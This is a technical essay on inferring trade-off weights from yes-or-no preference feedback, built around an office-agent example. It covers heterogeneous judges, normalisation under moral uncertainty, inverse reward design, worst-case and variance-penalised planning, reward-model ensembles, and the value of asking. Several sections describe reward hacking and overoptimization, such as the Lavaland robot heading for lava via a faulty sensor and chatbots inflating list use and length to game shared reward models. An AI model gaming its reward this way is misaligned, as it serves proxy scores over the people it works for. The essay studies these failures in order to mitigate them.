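### Why the theorem doesn't rule out learning λ

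The office agent could assign a value to every job because the value of an hour and the value of a document were the same across jobs. Each yes-or-no answer compared some number of hours with some number of documents. By varying the ratio, the agent could work out how many documents an hour was worth.

Now suppose the agent works for two departments, accounts and design, and the manager cares more about one than the other. A job in a department is worth

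s(b − λh),

where s is the importance of that department. Since s is positive, it never changes the sign, so the manager's verdicts reveal that λ is 2.6 and nothing about s. This doesn't matter while the agent chooses between jobs in the same department. But suppose it has time for either an accounts job that saves 3 hours and loses nothing or a design job that saves 8 hours and loses one document. They are worth 3 and 5.4, each multiplied by its department's s. The accounts job is better if accounts matters more than 1.8 times as much as design. No number of verdicts on single jobs will tell the agent whether it does.

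A language model's prompts are like a very large number of departments. A reward model scores answers to different prompts on one scale, but that scale rests on the assumption that its learned features count equally for every prompt. If a factual error matters more in a medical answer than in a quiz answer, comparisons between answers to the same prompt may not reveal this.

The agent can still learn the missing number from yes-or-no answers if it asks the manager to compare jobs from different departments. If the manager prefers the accounts job to the design job, accounts matters more than 1.8 times as much as design, and each further comparison can halve the remaining range. For language models, the equivalent question is which of two whole models someone prefers. Whitfill and Slocum could ask this when the models differed on three prompts, but they point out that choosing between two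 complete chatbots might take a labeller weeks.

Money can also serve as the shared unit without asking anyone to name an amount. *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common format in contingent valuation surveys, a single yes-or-no question modelled as a vote on a proposal with a stated cost. Researchers can vary the cost between respondents to estimate what the benefit is worth to them. This is the break-even test with money in place of hours. Economists think this format encourages honest answers if the payment would be compulsory and the survey has real consequences, but each answer gives little information. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) describes the same technique applied to language models. Researchers inferred the value of hotel room features from the models' yes-or-no choices at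 different prices.

### Judges with different weights

The manager is one person, but chatbot developers collect answers from many people, often without recording who gave each answer. Suppose 70% of the office's staff have a λ of 2 and 30% have a λ of 7.5, and the agent should maximise what its work is worth to them on average. The average λ is 3.65. A job that saves 5 hours and loses 2 documents is worth 1 to the larger group, −10 to the smaller one and −2.3 on average.

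If everyone makes logistic errors with β = 1, 73% of the larger group and almost nobody in the smaller group will approve of the job, which is 51.2% of the staff. An agent that treats these answers as coming from a single judge infers that the job is worth about 0.05 and that λ is 2.48, so it does the job. The approval rate would still be 51.2% if the smaller group's λ were 20.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give a similar example and explain the bias. They show that when the differences between options follow a normal distribution, fitting one set of weights to everyone's answers gives a weighted average of their individual weights. Each person's influence is proportional to the average of p(1 − p), where p is that person's chance of saying yes. This average is largest for someone who answers at random and close to zero for someone who is nearly certain, so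 the people who care most have the least influence.

A wider range of jobs can help. If everybody judged without error, nobody would approve jobs with a ratio below 2, 70% would approve those between 2 and 7.5, and everyone would approve those above 7.5. The agent could then infer each group's size and weight and calculate the average weight, 3.65. But using that average assumes that an hour matters equally to everyone. If the smaller group cared three times as much about both hours and documents, the weight that maximises average worth would be 5.09, even though the error-free answers would be the same.

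Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, state that two populations can give the same answers at the same rates and still differ in which option has the higher average utility, unless the chance of preferring one option to another is a linear function of the difference in their utilities. Standard training instead ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats a randomly drawn alternative.

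*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with three equally common types of reader and three summary lengths.

| Reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average but the highest Borda count, because with logistic errors they win about 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative. The ranking can also depend on which answers the developer showed people. In another example, increasing one answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two.

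### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues' remedy, the sign estimator, changes only the training objective. Standard training maximises the probability of the observed answers, which fits the weights to how often people prefer each option. The sign estimator instead uses the weights that correctly predict the most individual answers, so only the majority's choice on each question matters.

The method assumes that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. In that case, the majority prefers whichever option has the higher average utility, so predicting majorities correctly also ranks the options correctly. If half the staff had a λ of 2 and half had a λ of 7.5, approval with logistic errors would be exactly 50% at a ratio of 4.75, the average λ. The assumption fails if the split is 70 to 30. At β = 1, the majority would still approve of the job worth −2.3 on average,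 and so would an agent that follows majorities.

To recover the average weights and not just a ranking, the data must also include differences between options in every direction, including the very small differences found in close cases. The method's error bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of answers, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many answers.

Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people, each built from a real person's answers to about 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one chatbot reply to another. Compared with standard training, the method reduced the angle between the learned weights and the true average weights from 63° to 41°, and disagreement with the average preference from 12% to 8%. The simulated people didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method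 tolerates some asymmetry. An angle of 41° is still large, though, even with the low rate of disagreement.

### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by what they call distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method actually achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that a method may achieve only half of what was possible. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, that everyone makes logistic errors with the same β, and that the number of people is unlimited. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

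(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

The proof uses a population whose answers don't reveal which option is best. At β = 5, someone choosing between a utility of 1 and a utility of 0 picks correctly 99.3% of the time. Suppose about 2.5% of people value option A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other option at 0.01. The small group almost always chooses A, and the large group prefers the alternatives so slightly that it chooses almost at random. These effects cancel out, so every pair of options splits 50 to 50. A is about 2.5 times as good as any other option on average, but the answers don't distinguish it from the others, so with many options a guess will nearly always be wrong.

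| β | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for standard RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.00 |

The bounds get worse as people become more reliable, because errors reveal how strong a preference is. The upper bound for RLHF applies when there is no limit on how far the model can move from its starting point. With a limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. It can even be unbounded, depending on how the developer chooses the pairs to compare.

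Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion with or without such a limit. It looks for a policy, possibly a random mixture of answers, that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. It does this without giving each answer a score. For example, if most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, it mixes all three.

These are worst cases, and real populations may be much easier. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove that a system that knows its users' groups can meet the same bound for every group at once, even if the groups overlap. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite and the system is free to choose it, the distortion approaches 1. They tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The distortion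 for the worst-off group averaged 1.28 with Nash learning, which ignores groups, and 1.08 with their method. Both are far below the worst cases, though choosing among four coffees is much simpler than training a chatbot.

### Asking each judge for a little more

Many of these results depend on each person giving only one answer. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences, under mild conditions on its structure. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers from the same person to estimate how much people disagree, and partly correct DPO for that disagreement.

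*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that asking people the same question twice helps show why they disagree. Suppose half the staff approve of a job. The staff may be permanently divided, they may all be undecided and answer at random, or they may have no view and pick an answer because the form requires one. Anonymous yes-or-no answers can't separate these cases. If the agent asks each person twice, a permanently divided staff will repeat their answers, while people who answer at random will contradict themselves half the time. To separate undecided people from those with no view, the form must also let people abstain. The researchers tested this only on synthetic data, and real people may remember their first answer.

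Developers can also record how strongly or how quickly people answer. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on graded answers, and the models predict the strength of a preference to within one level about 85% of the time. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times and recovers differences in utility better than Bradley–Terry does, but its advantage shrinks as response times become a noisier sign of preference strength.

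An agent that knows everyone's weights must still combine them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that when utilities are weighted sums, aligning a system to many people is a form of voting over weights. People may then have a reason to lie about their weights. If the agent used the average λ, someone with a λ of 7.5 could report 50 to pull the average up. The paper's main example of a rule that removes this incentive is picking one person at random and using their weights.

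### Several objectives

*Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) assumes a small number of hidden weight vectors, each of which applies some of the time, instead of one fixed set of weights. This can describe a mixed population of judges, or one manager who is stricter about lost documents before an audit. *Preference-Based Estimation of Achievement Scalarising Function Parameters via Ordinal Regression* (2026) uses preferences to estimate both the weights and the levels a person hopes to reach on each objective, such as at least five hours saved and at most one document lost.

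In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026), the judge can prefer either option, call them equal, or refuse to make the trade-off by calling them incomparable when each is better in some respect. These refusals show the agent where objectives conflict, though researchers usually discard them as unhelpful.

This makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no response model that treats these four answers sensibly can give a convex training problem, so training can settle on a solution that isn't the best one. In their own model, the chance of each answer depends only on the sum of the differences across objectives and on how widely those differences are spread. If the manager gains 3 on one objective and loses 1 on another, her answers have the same probabilities as if the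 gain and loss were swapped. The agent can therefore learn the total and the degree of conflict without learning which objective gained and which lost.

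## Averaging over possible weights and planning for the worst

Suppose the agent still doesn't know λ and has to choose a job anyway. The argument that uncertainty will protect it runs as follows:

1. The agent does not know λ.
2. It represents its ignorance as a probability distribution over possible values.
3. An agent that gives several values a real chance does not believe that any one of them is right.
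4. So it will not act as if one value were right, and cannot commit itself to a wrong one.

The premises are about what the agent believes, so a conclusion about what it does also depends on how it turns beliefs into choices. The conclusion is false if the agent uses the most common rule, which is to pick the option with the highest expected U.

### An average acts like a fixed weight

Suppose a job saves 8 hours but loses 2 documents, and the agent thinks λ is equally likely to be 1 or 5. The job is worth 8 − 2λ, which is 6 if λ is 1 and −2 if λ is 5. The average is 2, which is better than doing nothing, so the agent does the job. An agent with λ fixed at 3 also values the job at 2 and does it. If λ is really 5, both agents are wrong to do the job.

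This is true of any job and any belief, because

expected U = E[b − λh]
= b − E[λ] × h,

where E stands for the average under the agent's belief. The last line is the formula for U with λ fixed at its posterior mean, so the two agents rank every set of jobs identically. The same holds with several weights. It also holds if the agent is unsure about b and h, provided that its uncertainty about them is independent of λ. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, make this point about their own method. They warn that maximising expected reward would ignore the uncertainty they had worked to obtain.

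Only the mean of the belief matters, however wide the belief is. An agent that assigns 97% probability to λ = 0 and 3% to λ = 100 also has a mean of 3, so it also does the job, even though the job is worth −192 at λ = 100.

Averaging is still a reasonable rule. If the agent worked in a hundred offices, half with a λ of 1 and half with a λ of 5, doing this job once in each would be worth 200 in total. No other fixed weight would do better on average, as long as the belief is right. But an agent in a single office works for one manager, whose λ is the same every week. If the job comes up weekly, a year of it is worth either 312 or −104 to her, so repeating the job doesn't average out the risk.

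Unlike the agent with a fixed weight of 3, the agent with a belief updates its mean when the manager answers. It can also work out whether a question is worth asking before it acts. Between answers, though, it still acts on a single weight.

### The average depends on the unit

The office model sets the value of an hour at 1. This didn't matter while the agent was only interpreting answers, because multiplying U by a positive number never changes its sign, but it does matter when the agent averages over different values of λ.

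For example, a job might save 2 hours and lose 1 document, with λ again equal to 1 or 5. The agent can measure the job's worth in hours, as b − λh, or in documents, as b/λ − h. It can also scale the two weights so that they add up to 1, which gives (b − λh)/(1 + λ).

| Scale | Worth at λ = 1 | Worth at λ = 5 | Average | Decision | Equivalent fixed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 1 | −3 | −1 | no | 3 |
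| Documents | 1 | −0.6 | 0.2 | yes | 1.67 |
| Weights add up to 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | tie | 2 |

All three scales give the job the same sign at each λ, so a faithful judge would answer identically under all of them. The scales differ in the relative sizes of the gain and the mistake. In hours, the mistake at λ = 5 is three times as large as the gain at λ = 1, while in documents it is smaller than the gain. The mathematical reason is that the average of 1/λ (here 0.6) is not 1 divided by the average of λ (one third).

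The agent can't learn which scale to use from more feedback of the same kind. In their survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues note that comparisons identify rewards only in relative terms, so developers have to impose a convention or use the reward model only for ranking. The agent can't infer the scale from the manager's mistakes either, because they reveal only the product of her scale and her reliability.

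Knowing why λ is uncertain can help the agent choose which unit to average in. Suppose the agent knows what an hour of staff time is worth and is unsure only how long it takes to recreate a lost document. Then an hour is worth the same whether λ is 1 or 5, and averaging in hours is correct. If it knows what a document is worth but not whether the staff will do anything useful with the time they save, it should average in documents. Ackermans (2025) traces one version of the two-envelope paradox to neglecting this kind of uncertainty about the unit. In that puzzle, one envelope holds twice as much money as the other, and a faulty calculation suggests that you should expect to gain by switching, whichever envelope you hold.

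### Averaging over moral theories

Moral philosophers face the same problem when they are unsure which theory is right. Brian Tomasik's web essay *two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, on Reducing Suffering, describes a choice between sparing one human and sparing two elephants from pain. There is a 50% chance that every individual counts equally and a 50% chance that an elephant counts a quarter as much as a human because it has about a quarter as many neurons. If we measure value in humans, the two elephants are worth either 2 or 0.5, an average of 1.25, so we should help the elephants. If we measure it in pairs of elephants, the human is worth either 0.5 or 2, also an average of 1.25, so we should help the human.

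The Reducing Suffering essay distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. If we have settled what matters and are only unsure how elephants' brains work, there is one utility function, and the calculation in its units is right. If we are unsure what matters, there are two utility functions with no fixed relative scale. Multiplying one by 1,000 leaves its recommendations unchanged but lets it dominate the average. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) makes the same point about training an AI system on a probability-weighted sum of moral theories. A theory would get far too much influence if its values happened to be expressed in millionths of a unit.

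*Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* argues for fixing the unit we know most directly. In an example it takes from Karnofsky (2018), a chicken counts for either 1% of a human or nothing, with equal probability. If the human is the unit, a chicken's expected weight is 0.5%, and helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 people. If the chicken is the unit, a human is worth either 100 chickens or an astronomical number of them, and helping the people is always better. The essay favors the human unit because we understand suffering through our own experience of it. It acknowledges that the same problem arises within human values, for example when comparing pain with frustrated wishes, and suggests a separate calculation for each possible unit. If the office agent measured worth in documents and gave any probability to λ = 0, it would have the same problem, because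 every job that saved time would have infinite expected worth.

Another approach is to put the theories on a common scale by a statistical rule. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* discusses six such rules. For example, suppose the agent can do nothing, do a small job (3, 1), or do a larger job (8, 2). These options are worth 0, 2 and 6 at λ = 1, and 0, −2 and −2 at λ = 5. Range normalisation divides each value by the gap between the best and worst options, which is 6 at λ = 1 and 2 at λ = 5. The larger job then scores 1 and −1, which average to 0, the same as doing nothing.

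| Normalisation | What it makes equal across theories | Result for (8, 2) against doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Gap between best and worst option | tie |
| Max-mean | Gap between best option and average | do the job |
| Mean-min | Gap between average and worst option | do nothing |
| Variance | Variance of the options' worth | do the job |
| Deviation from the median | Average distance from the median option | tie |
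| Mean difference | Average distance between two options | tie |

The small job is not the best choice at any λ, but without it all six methods would produce a tie. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post on related work, reports that every method it considers depends on irrelevant options in this way, and that none is clearly superior.

*Statistical normalization methods* tentatively favours normalising by variance, on the principle that equally probable theories should have equal influence. It also recommends normalising over all the options an agent might ever face, instead of one menu at a time as in the table. Menu-by-menu rules can lead to cycles, in which an agent picks A over B, B over C and C over A. They also prevent a theory from treating some decisions as more important than others. But to normalise over all options, the agent would need to know the distribution of all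 possible jobs, which is much harder.

A commenter on the forum post suggested fixing the value of a dollar across theories, as the office model fixes the value of an hour. The commenter later found an error in the reasoning, but still thought the idea sensible for learning someone's values, though not for moral uncertainty. Fixing the value of an hour is similarly defensible in the office because every plausible manager cares about saving time. It is still an assumption, and the agent's equivalent weight of 3 depends on it as much as on the manager's answers.

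### Inverse reward design

An agent that averages over possible weights ignores how widely its belief is spread. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted a robot to use that spread to recognise when it should be careful. In their example, a designer named Alice writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt to reach a target. She forgets about lava because her test environment has none. Her reward therefore assigns lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that takes the reward literally may later drive into it.

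Their remedy, inverse reward design, treats the reward that Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, not as a definition of it. The main assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. For any candidate true reward w, let V be what the behaviour produced by the written reward in that environment would be worth under w. Then

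P(written reward | w) = e^(βV) / Z(w),

where β is the designer's reliability and Z(w) adds up the same expression over all the rewards the designer could have written. The robot then updates its belief about w by Bayes' rule.

In the second office, suppose a designer tested the agent on two jobs, fixing the search index (2, 0) and compressing old files (6, 2), and settled on a weight of 2.1. Any weight above 2 makes the agent choose the index. The agent should therefore not conclude that λ is near 2.1, only that the designer probably preferred the index. If half the weights the designer could have written lead to each job, and β = 1, the likelihood is proportional to

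1 / (1 + e^(−(2λ − 4))),

which is 0.12 at λ = 1 and 0.998 at λ = 5. Starting from even odds, the agent ends up giving λ = 5 a probability of 89%. A written weight of 50 would have had exactly the same effect. If neither test job had lost any documents, V would be the same for every λ and the agent's belief would not have moved at all, whatever number the designer wrote. Lost documents would be this agent's lava.

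Z(w) is hard to compute because the robot has to work out how it would behave under every reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of possible rewards. The other works out how the written reward makes the robot behave in the test environment, then treats that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it, with β setting the number of demonstrations.

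The method was tested in Lavaland, a simulated grid. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of each test map was lava. In the simplest version, the robot could identify all four terrain types, including lava. In another, it had two sensors that agreed during training, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. This tested reward hacking, because a robot that relied on the wrong sensor would head for the lava.

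In two harder versions, the robot saw only 50 numbers for each square, with no indicator for lava. The written reward gave 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The researchers fitted this reward to the raw numbers in one version and applied it to the output of a terrain classifier trained without examples of lava in the other.

The robot that used inverse reward design entered lava on far fewer runs than the literal robot. The classifier version was the hardest for every method, partly because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as the target. The result supports the claim that the method can account for what the designer left out, but the researchers measured only whether the robot touched lava, so a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score. Their model also assumes that the true reward is close to a weighted sum of the available features.

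### Worst-case planning needs a reference point

The Lavaland robot's caution came from worst-case planning, which means choosing the option whose value is highest under the least favourable weight still thought plausible. The robot draws a sample of weights from its posterior and picks the path that maximises

the minimum, over the sampled weights, of the path's reward.

For the office job (8, 2), the minimum of 6 and −2 is −2, so the agent does nothing. The manager avoids a loss of 2 if λ is 5 but misses a gain of 6 if λ is 1.

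With a single λ, the worst case for any harmful job is always the highest weight. Worst-case planning therefore leads to the same choices as fixing λ at 5, so the agent again acts as if one value were right, though a more cautious one. The agent also has to decide which values are too unlikely to consider. If it believes the manager sometimes errs, no answer can entirely rule out a high λ, and the more weights it samples, the more extreme the highest one will tend to be.

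When there are several harms, the rule can use different worst-case weights for different jobs. Suppose that under one candidate set of weights, a lost document wastes 5 hours and an interruption wastes none, while under another, a lost document wastes 1 hour and an interruption wastes 4. A plan that causes one of each wastes 5 hours under either candidate. But if the agent takes the worst case separately at each step, it counts 5 hours for the document and 4 for the interruption, and neither candidate gives that total of 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this stricter version substantially more robust in Lavaland. They attribute this to the limited sample, which may contain one weight vector that makes lava bad and another that makes grass bad, but none that makes everything bad at once.

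Worst-case planning also depends on which option counts as zero. In the office, doing nothing is worth 0 at every λ. Suppose instead that the previous software already did the job (8, 2) every week, and the agent measures other options against that. Stopping is then worth −6 if λ is 1 and 2 if λ is 5. The worst case is −6, so the agent keeps doing the job it refused when doing nothing counted as zero. In general, the agent chooses the reference option unless another option is better at every plausible weight. Changing the reference option never affects an agent that maximises the average.

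Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points. If the starting position counts as zero, the robot stays where it is when it is very unsure. If the average behaviour from training counts as zero, the robot tries to do what it would have done in training. The third option compares each path with all the other available paths. Training behaviour worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

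They also admit that the robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. It would go around a giant pot of gold as carefully as around lava, because neither appeared in its training. They expected that asking the designer questions would be the key to fixing this.

Later methods give the worst case less weight. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) balances the average reward against the conditional value at risk, which is the average reward over a chosen worst fraction of cases. For the job (8, 2), the average is 2 and the worst half of cases averages −2. If the agent gives the two equal weight, the job scores 0, as it would with λ fixed at 4. In that paper's experiments, balancing the two did better overall than pure worst-case planning or ignoring risk.

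Its successor, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), uses a human demonstrator's behaviour as the reference point. The agent imitates the demonstrator where it is unsure and departs from the demonstration where it is confident of an improvement. This is a sensible default when the demonstrator is competent, but a bad one when the demonstrator often loses documents.

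### Penalising uncertainty

An agent can penalize variance, the average squared distance from the mean, instead of looking only at the worst cases. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) subtracts the full variance from the expected reward. Its robot consistently took more certain actions than one that ignored risk, but while it was still unsure of the true reward, it took very safe routes that earned much less.

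In the office, the variance of U is h² times the variance of λ. For the job (8, 2) it is 4 × 4 = 16, so the score is 2 − 16 = −14. Because the penalty grows with the square of the harm, no fixed weight leads to the same choices. If the agent subtracts only a tenth of the variance, the job scores 0.4 and the agent accepts it. A job ten times the size, (80, 20), scores 20 − 160 = −140 and the agent refuses it. But the agent would accept ten separate (8, 2) jobs if it scored them one at a time, even though their total effect on the manager is the same.

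The variance penalty can also rule out a job that is an improvement under every candidate weight. Rebuilding the whole drive, from the first office, saves 30 hours and loses 5 documents, so it is worth 25 if λ is 1 and 5 if λ is 5. The mean is 15 and the variance is 100, which gives a score of −85. Worst-case planning would accept the job because its lowest value, 5, is still positive.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that averaging, worst-case planning and the variance penalty are all related to one formula. An imaginary adversary may change the probabilities that the agent assigns to different rewards, but pays for departing from the agent's belief. The cost is k times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The lowest score the adversary can achieve, including this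 cost, is

−k log E[e^(−r/k)],

where r is the uncertain reward and the average is over the agent's belief. If k is very large, changing the probabilities costs too much and the score is the mean. As k approaches zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst case. In between, the score is approximately

mean − variance/(2k),

and exactly that if the belief about r follows a normal distribution.

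For the job (8, 2), r is 6 or −2 with even odds, so the mean is 2 and the variance 16.

| k | Exact score | Mean − variance/(2k) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.31 | −6 |
| 0.1 | −1.93 | −78 |

At k = 4, the adversary raises the probability of the bad outcome from 50% to 88%. Under the exact formula, the agent does the job if k is above about 3.3. The approximation is fine for large k, but for small k it falls far below −2, the job's worst possible value. The exact score never falls below the worst case, so an agent using it would always favour rebuilding the drive.

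For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same k for the adversary as for the usual RLHF penalty on straying from the starting model, which leaves developers with one fewer number to tune. They acknowledge that the two numbers have different purposes and need not be equal. They also derive an optimistic counterpart, in which uncertainty raises the score; at k = 4, the job scores 3.74. The developer has to choose between caution and optimism, because a belief about the reward is compatible with either.

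A cautious score is also only as reliable as the uncertainty estimate it uses. With five reward models, the relative error in the estimated variance is about 71%. Ordinary training on comparisons also gives a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same label, which makes the uncertainty estimate less reliable.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of large reward models usually replace the posterior with an ensemble, a group of models they train separately for the same purpose. *RewardUQ* (2026) calls ensembles the predominant way of measuring a reward model's uncertainty. The members usually differ in their random seeds, which determine, for example, the order of the training examples. When the members disagree about a reply, developers can treat its score with caution.

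*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of this in RLHF. The researchers used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, in place of human judges, to label the training data. They trained ensembles of five smaller models on those labels and scored replies by the ensemble's mean, its minimum, or its mean minus a multiple of the variance. In some runs they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

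One test was best-of-n sampling, where a language model writes n replies and the reward model picks one. With up to 12,500 replies per prompt, ensembles improved the final result over the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the true score eventually fell when the ensemble used the mean of its models' scores, but not when it used the minimum or penalized variance.

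In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the problem on their own and eliminated it when combined with a small penalty for straying from the starting model. Eliminating it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably hurt performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and turned each into five reward models per task, giving 25 per task at each size. Those 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when used to pick the best of 16 replies, two models with different initial training chose different replies more than half the time. Models that shared their initial training agreed more often, including when they were wrong.

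The source of variety therefore mattered. On a summarisation task, a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to the starting model's 85.3% of the time when single reward models made the selection, 87.3% for ensembles that shared their initial training, and 90% for ensembles that did not. Cautious rules differed little from the plain mean, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. Much of the benefit in this study therefore came from averaging out individual errors, while caution about disagreement added little.

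The minimum also has the reference-point problem. Comparisons between replies to the same prompt determine each reward model's scores only up to an added constant. Suppose one model scores replies A and B at 2 and 1, and another scores them at 0 and 3. B has the higher minimum score. Adding 10 to both of the second model's scores doesn't change how it compares the replies, but A now has the higher minimum.

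Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by training each model to keep the sum of the two scores in a pair close to zero. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) likewise sets the average reward for each prompt to zero before taking the minimum over an ensemble.

### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Coste and colleagues explain that the minimum protects against an inflated score as long as at least one member doesn't inflate it. Eisenstein and colleagues found several cases where every member inflated the score. When they trained a chatbot for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, though lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries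 became short and left out numbers. Training had moved the language models far from the data, where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared errors matter. If J judges have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error as much as

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

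independent judges would. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth 1.67 independent ones, a hundred are worth 1.98, and no number is worth more than 2.

Choosing among many candidates makes the remaining error worse, because the winner is often the reply that the judges overrate most. For K candidates and an average score with error variance v, Afrin and Shihab bound the expected overrating by √(2v log K), setting aside any error that affects all replies to a prompt equally. Suppose each of five judges has normally distributed errors with a variance of 1. For 10,000 candidates, the bound is 1.9 if the judges' errors are independent and 3.3 if the correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.5.

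Disagreement among judges doesn't reveal an error that they all share. If five judges all overrate lists by 2 points, their scores are exactly what they would be if lists were 2 points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can separate these cases without further assumptions. Someone has to compare the scores with an outside measure of quality. If that measure is noisy, its own errors look like an error shared by all the judges. Two outside measures with independent errors, such as an exact automatic check and a judge from a different source, can solve this.

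*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) is consistent with this. It proves that a system trained on a growing ensemble converges to the behaviour that is best under the ensemble's mean reward. Adding members therefore helps if their errors average out to zero, but otherwise it only brings the system closer to the behaviour that is best under a biased mean.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) ranks replies by the lower end of a confidence interval for their reward. It proves that, under its model of how people give feedback, the shortfall from the best choice shrinks with the inverse square root of the amount of data, so four times as much data halves it.

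Liu and colleagues trained agents against the least favourable reward in a range defined by an assumed correlation with a proxy, rather than by an ensemble. They show that this worst-case training is equivalent to ordinary training with an added penalty, which makes it more practical. Its protection likewise covers only rewards within the assumed range.

An ensemble for the office could fail in the same way. The thousand verdicts without close cases fit every λ between 1 and 6, and a correct posterior would keep that whole range. But five networks trained on those verdicts might all settle near λ = 1.5, because they share an architecture and a training method. All five would then rate moving everything to a new drive as worthwhile, even though it would do serious harm if λ were 5. A cautious rule that penalises disagreement would apply almost no penalty, even with a hundred more networks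 of the same kind.

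## Asking and deferring while the weight is unknown

Worst-case planning and variance penalties make an agent careful by counting bad outcomes more heavily than good ones. An agent that maximises average reward can also be careful if it has a chance to ask before it acts.

Consider the job that saves 8 hours and loses 2 documents, with λ again equally likely to be 1 or 5. A manager who never makes mistakes will approve if her λ is 1 and object if it is 5.

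| What the agent does | Worth at λ = 1 | Worth at λ = 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The job, at once | 6 | −2 | 2 |
| Asks, then follows the answer | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Asking raises the average value of the job from 2 to 3. That gain of 1 is equivalent to an hour of the manager's time, so the agent should ask whenever a question takes less than an hour. An agent with λ fixed at 3 would not spend any of the manager's time on a question, because it is sure the job is worth 2. If the job comes up every week, one question at the start raises the average value of a year's work from 104 to 156, a gain of 52.

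### When an answer is worth having

Let a be the option the agent would choose without asking, and P(y) the probability of getting answer y. The value of asking is the sum, over all possible answers, of

P(y) × (expected U of the best option after y − expected U of a after y).

No term can be negative, and a term is zero if a remains the best option after that answer. So asking is worthwhile only if some answer would change the choice and the gain exceeds the cost.

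An answer can therefore be informative without being useful. The agent could learn the exact value of λ by asking about a job with a break-even ratio of 3. But if it could rebuild the whole drive, which is worthwhile at both possible values of λ, it would do so whatever the answer.

The value of asking also falls as the agent learns. Suppose λ is uniform between 2 and 3, and a job saves 5 hours and loses 2 documents. The job is worth between −1 and 1, and asking about it is worth 0.25. Once the range of λ narrows to between 2.25 and 2.75, asking is worth 0.125. If asking reduces the reward by 0.2, the agent asks under the wider range but not the narrower one. Under the narrower range, it would still ask about a job ten times the size, where the answer is worth 1.25.

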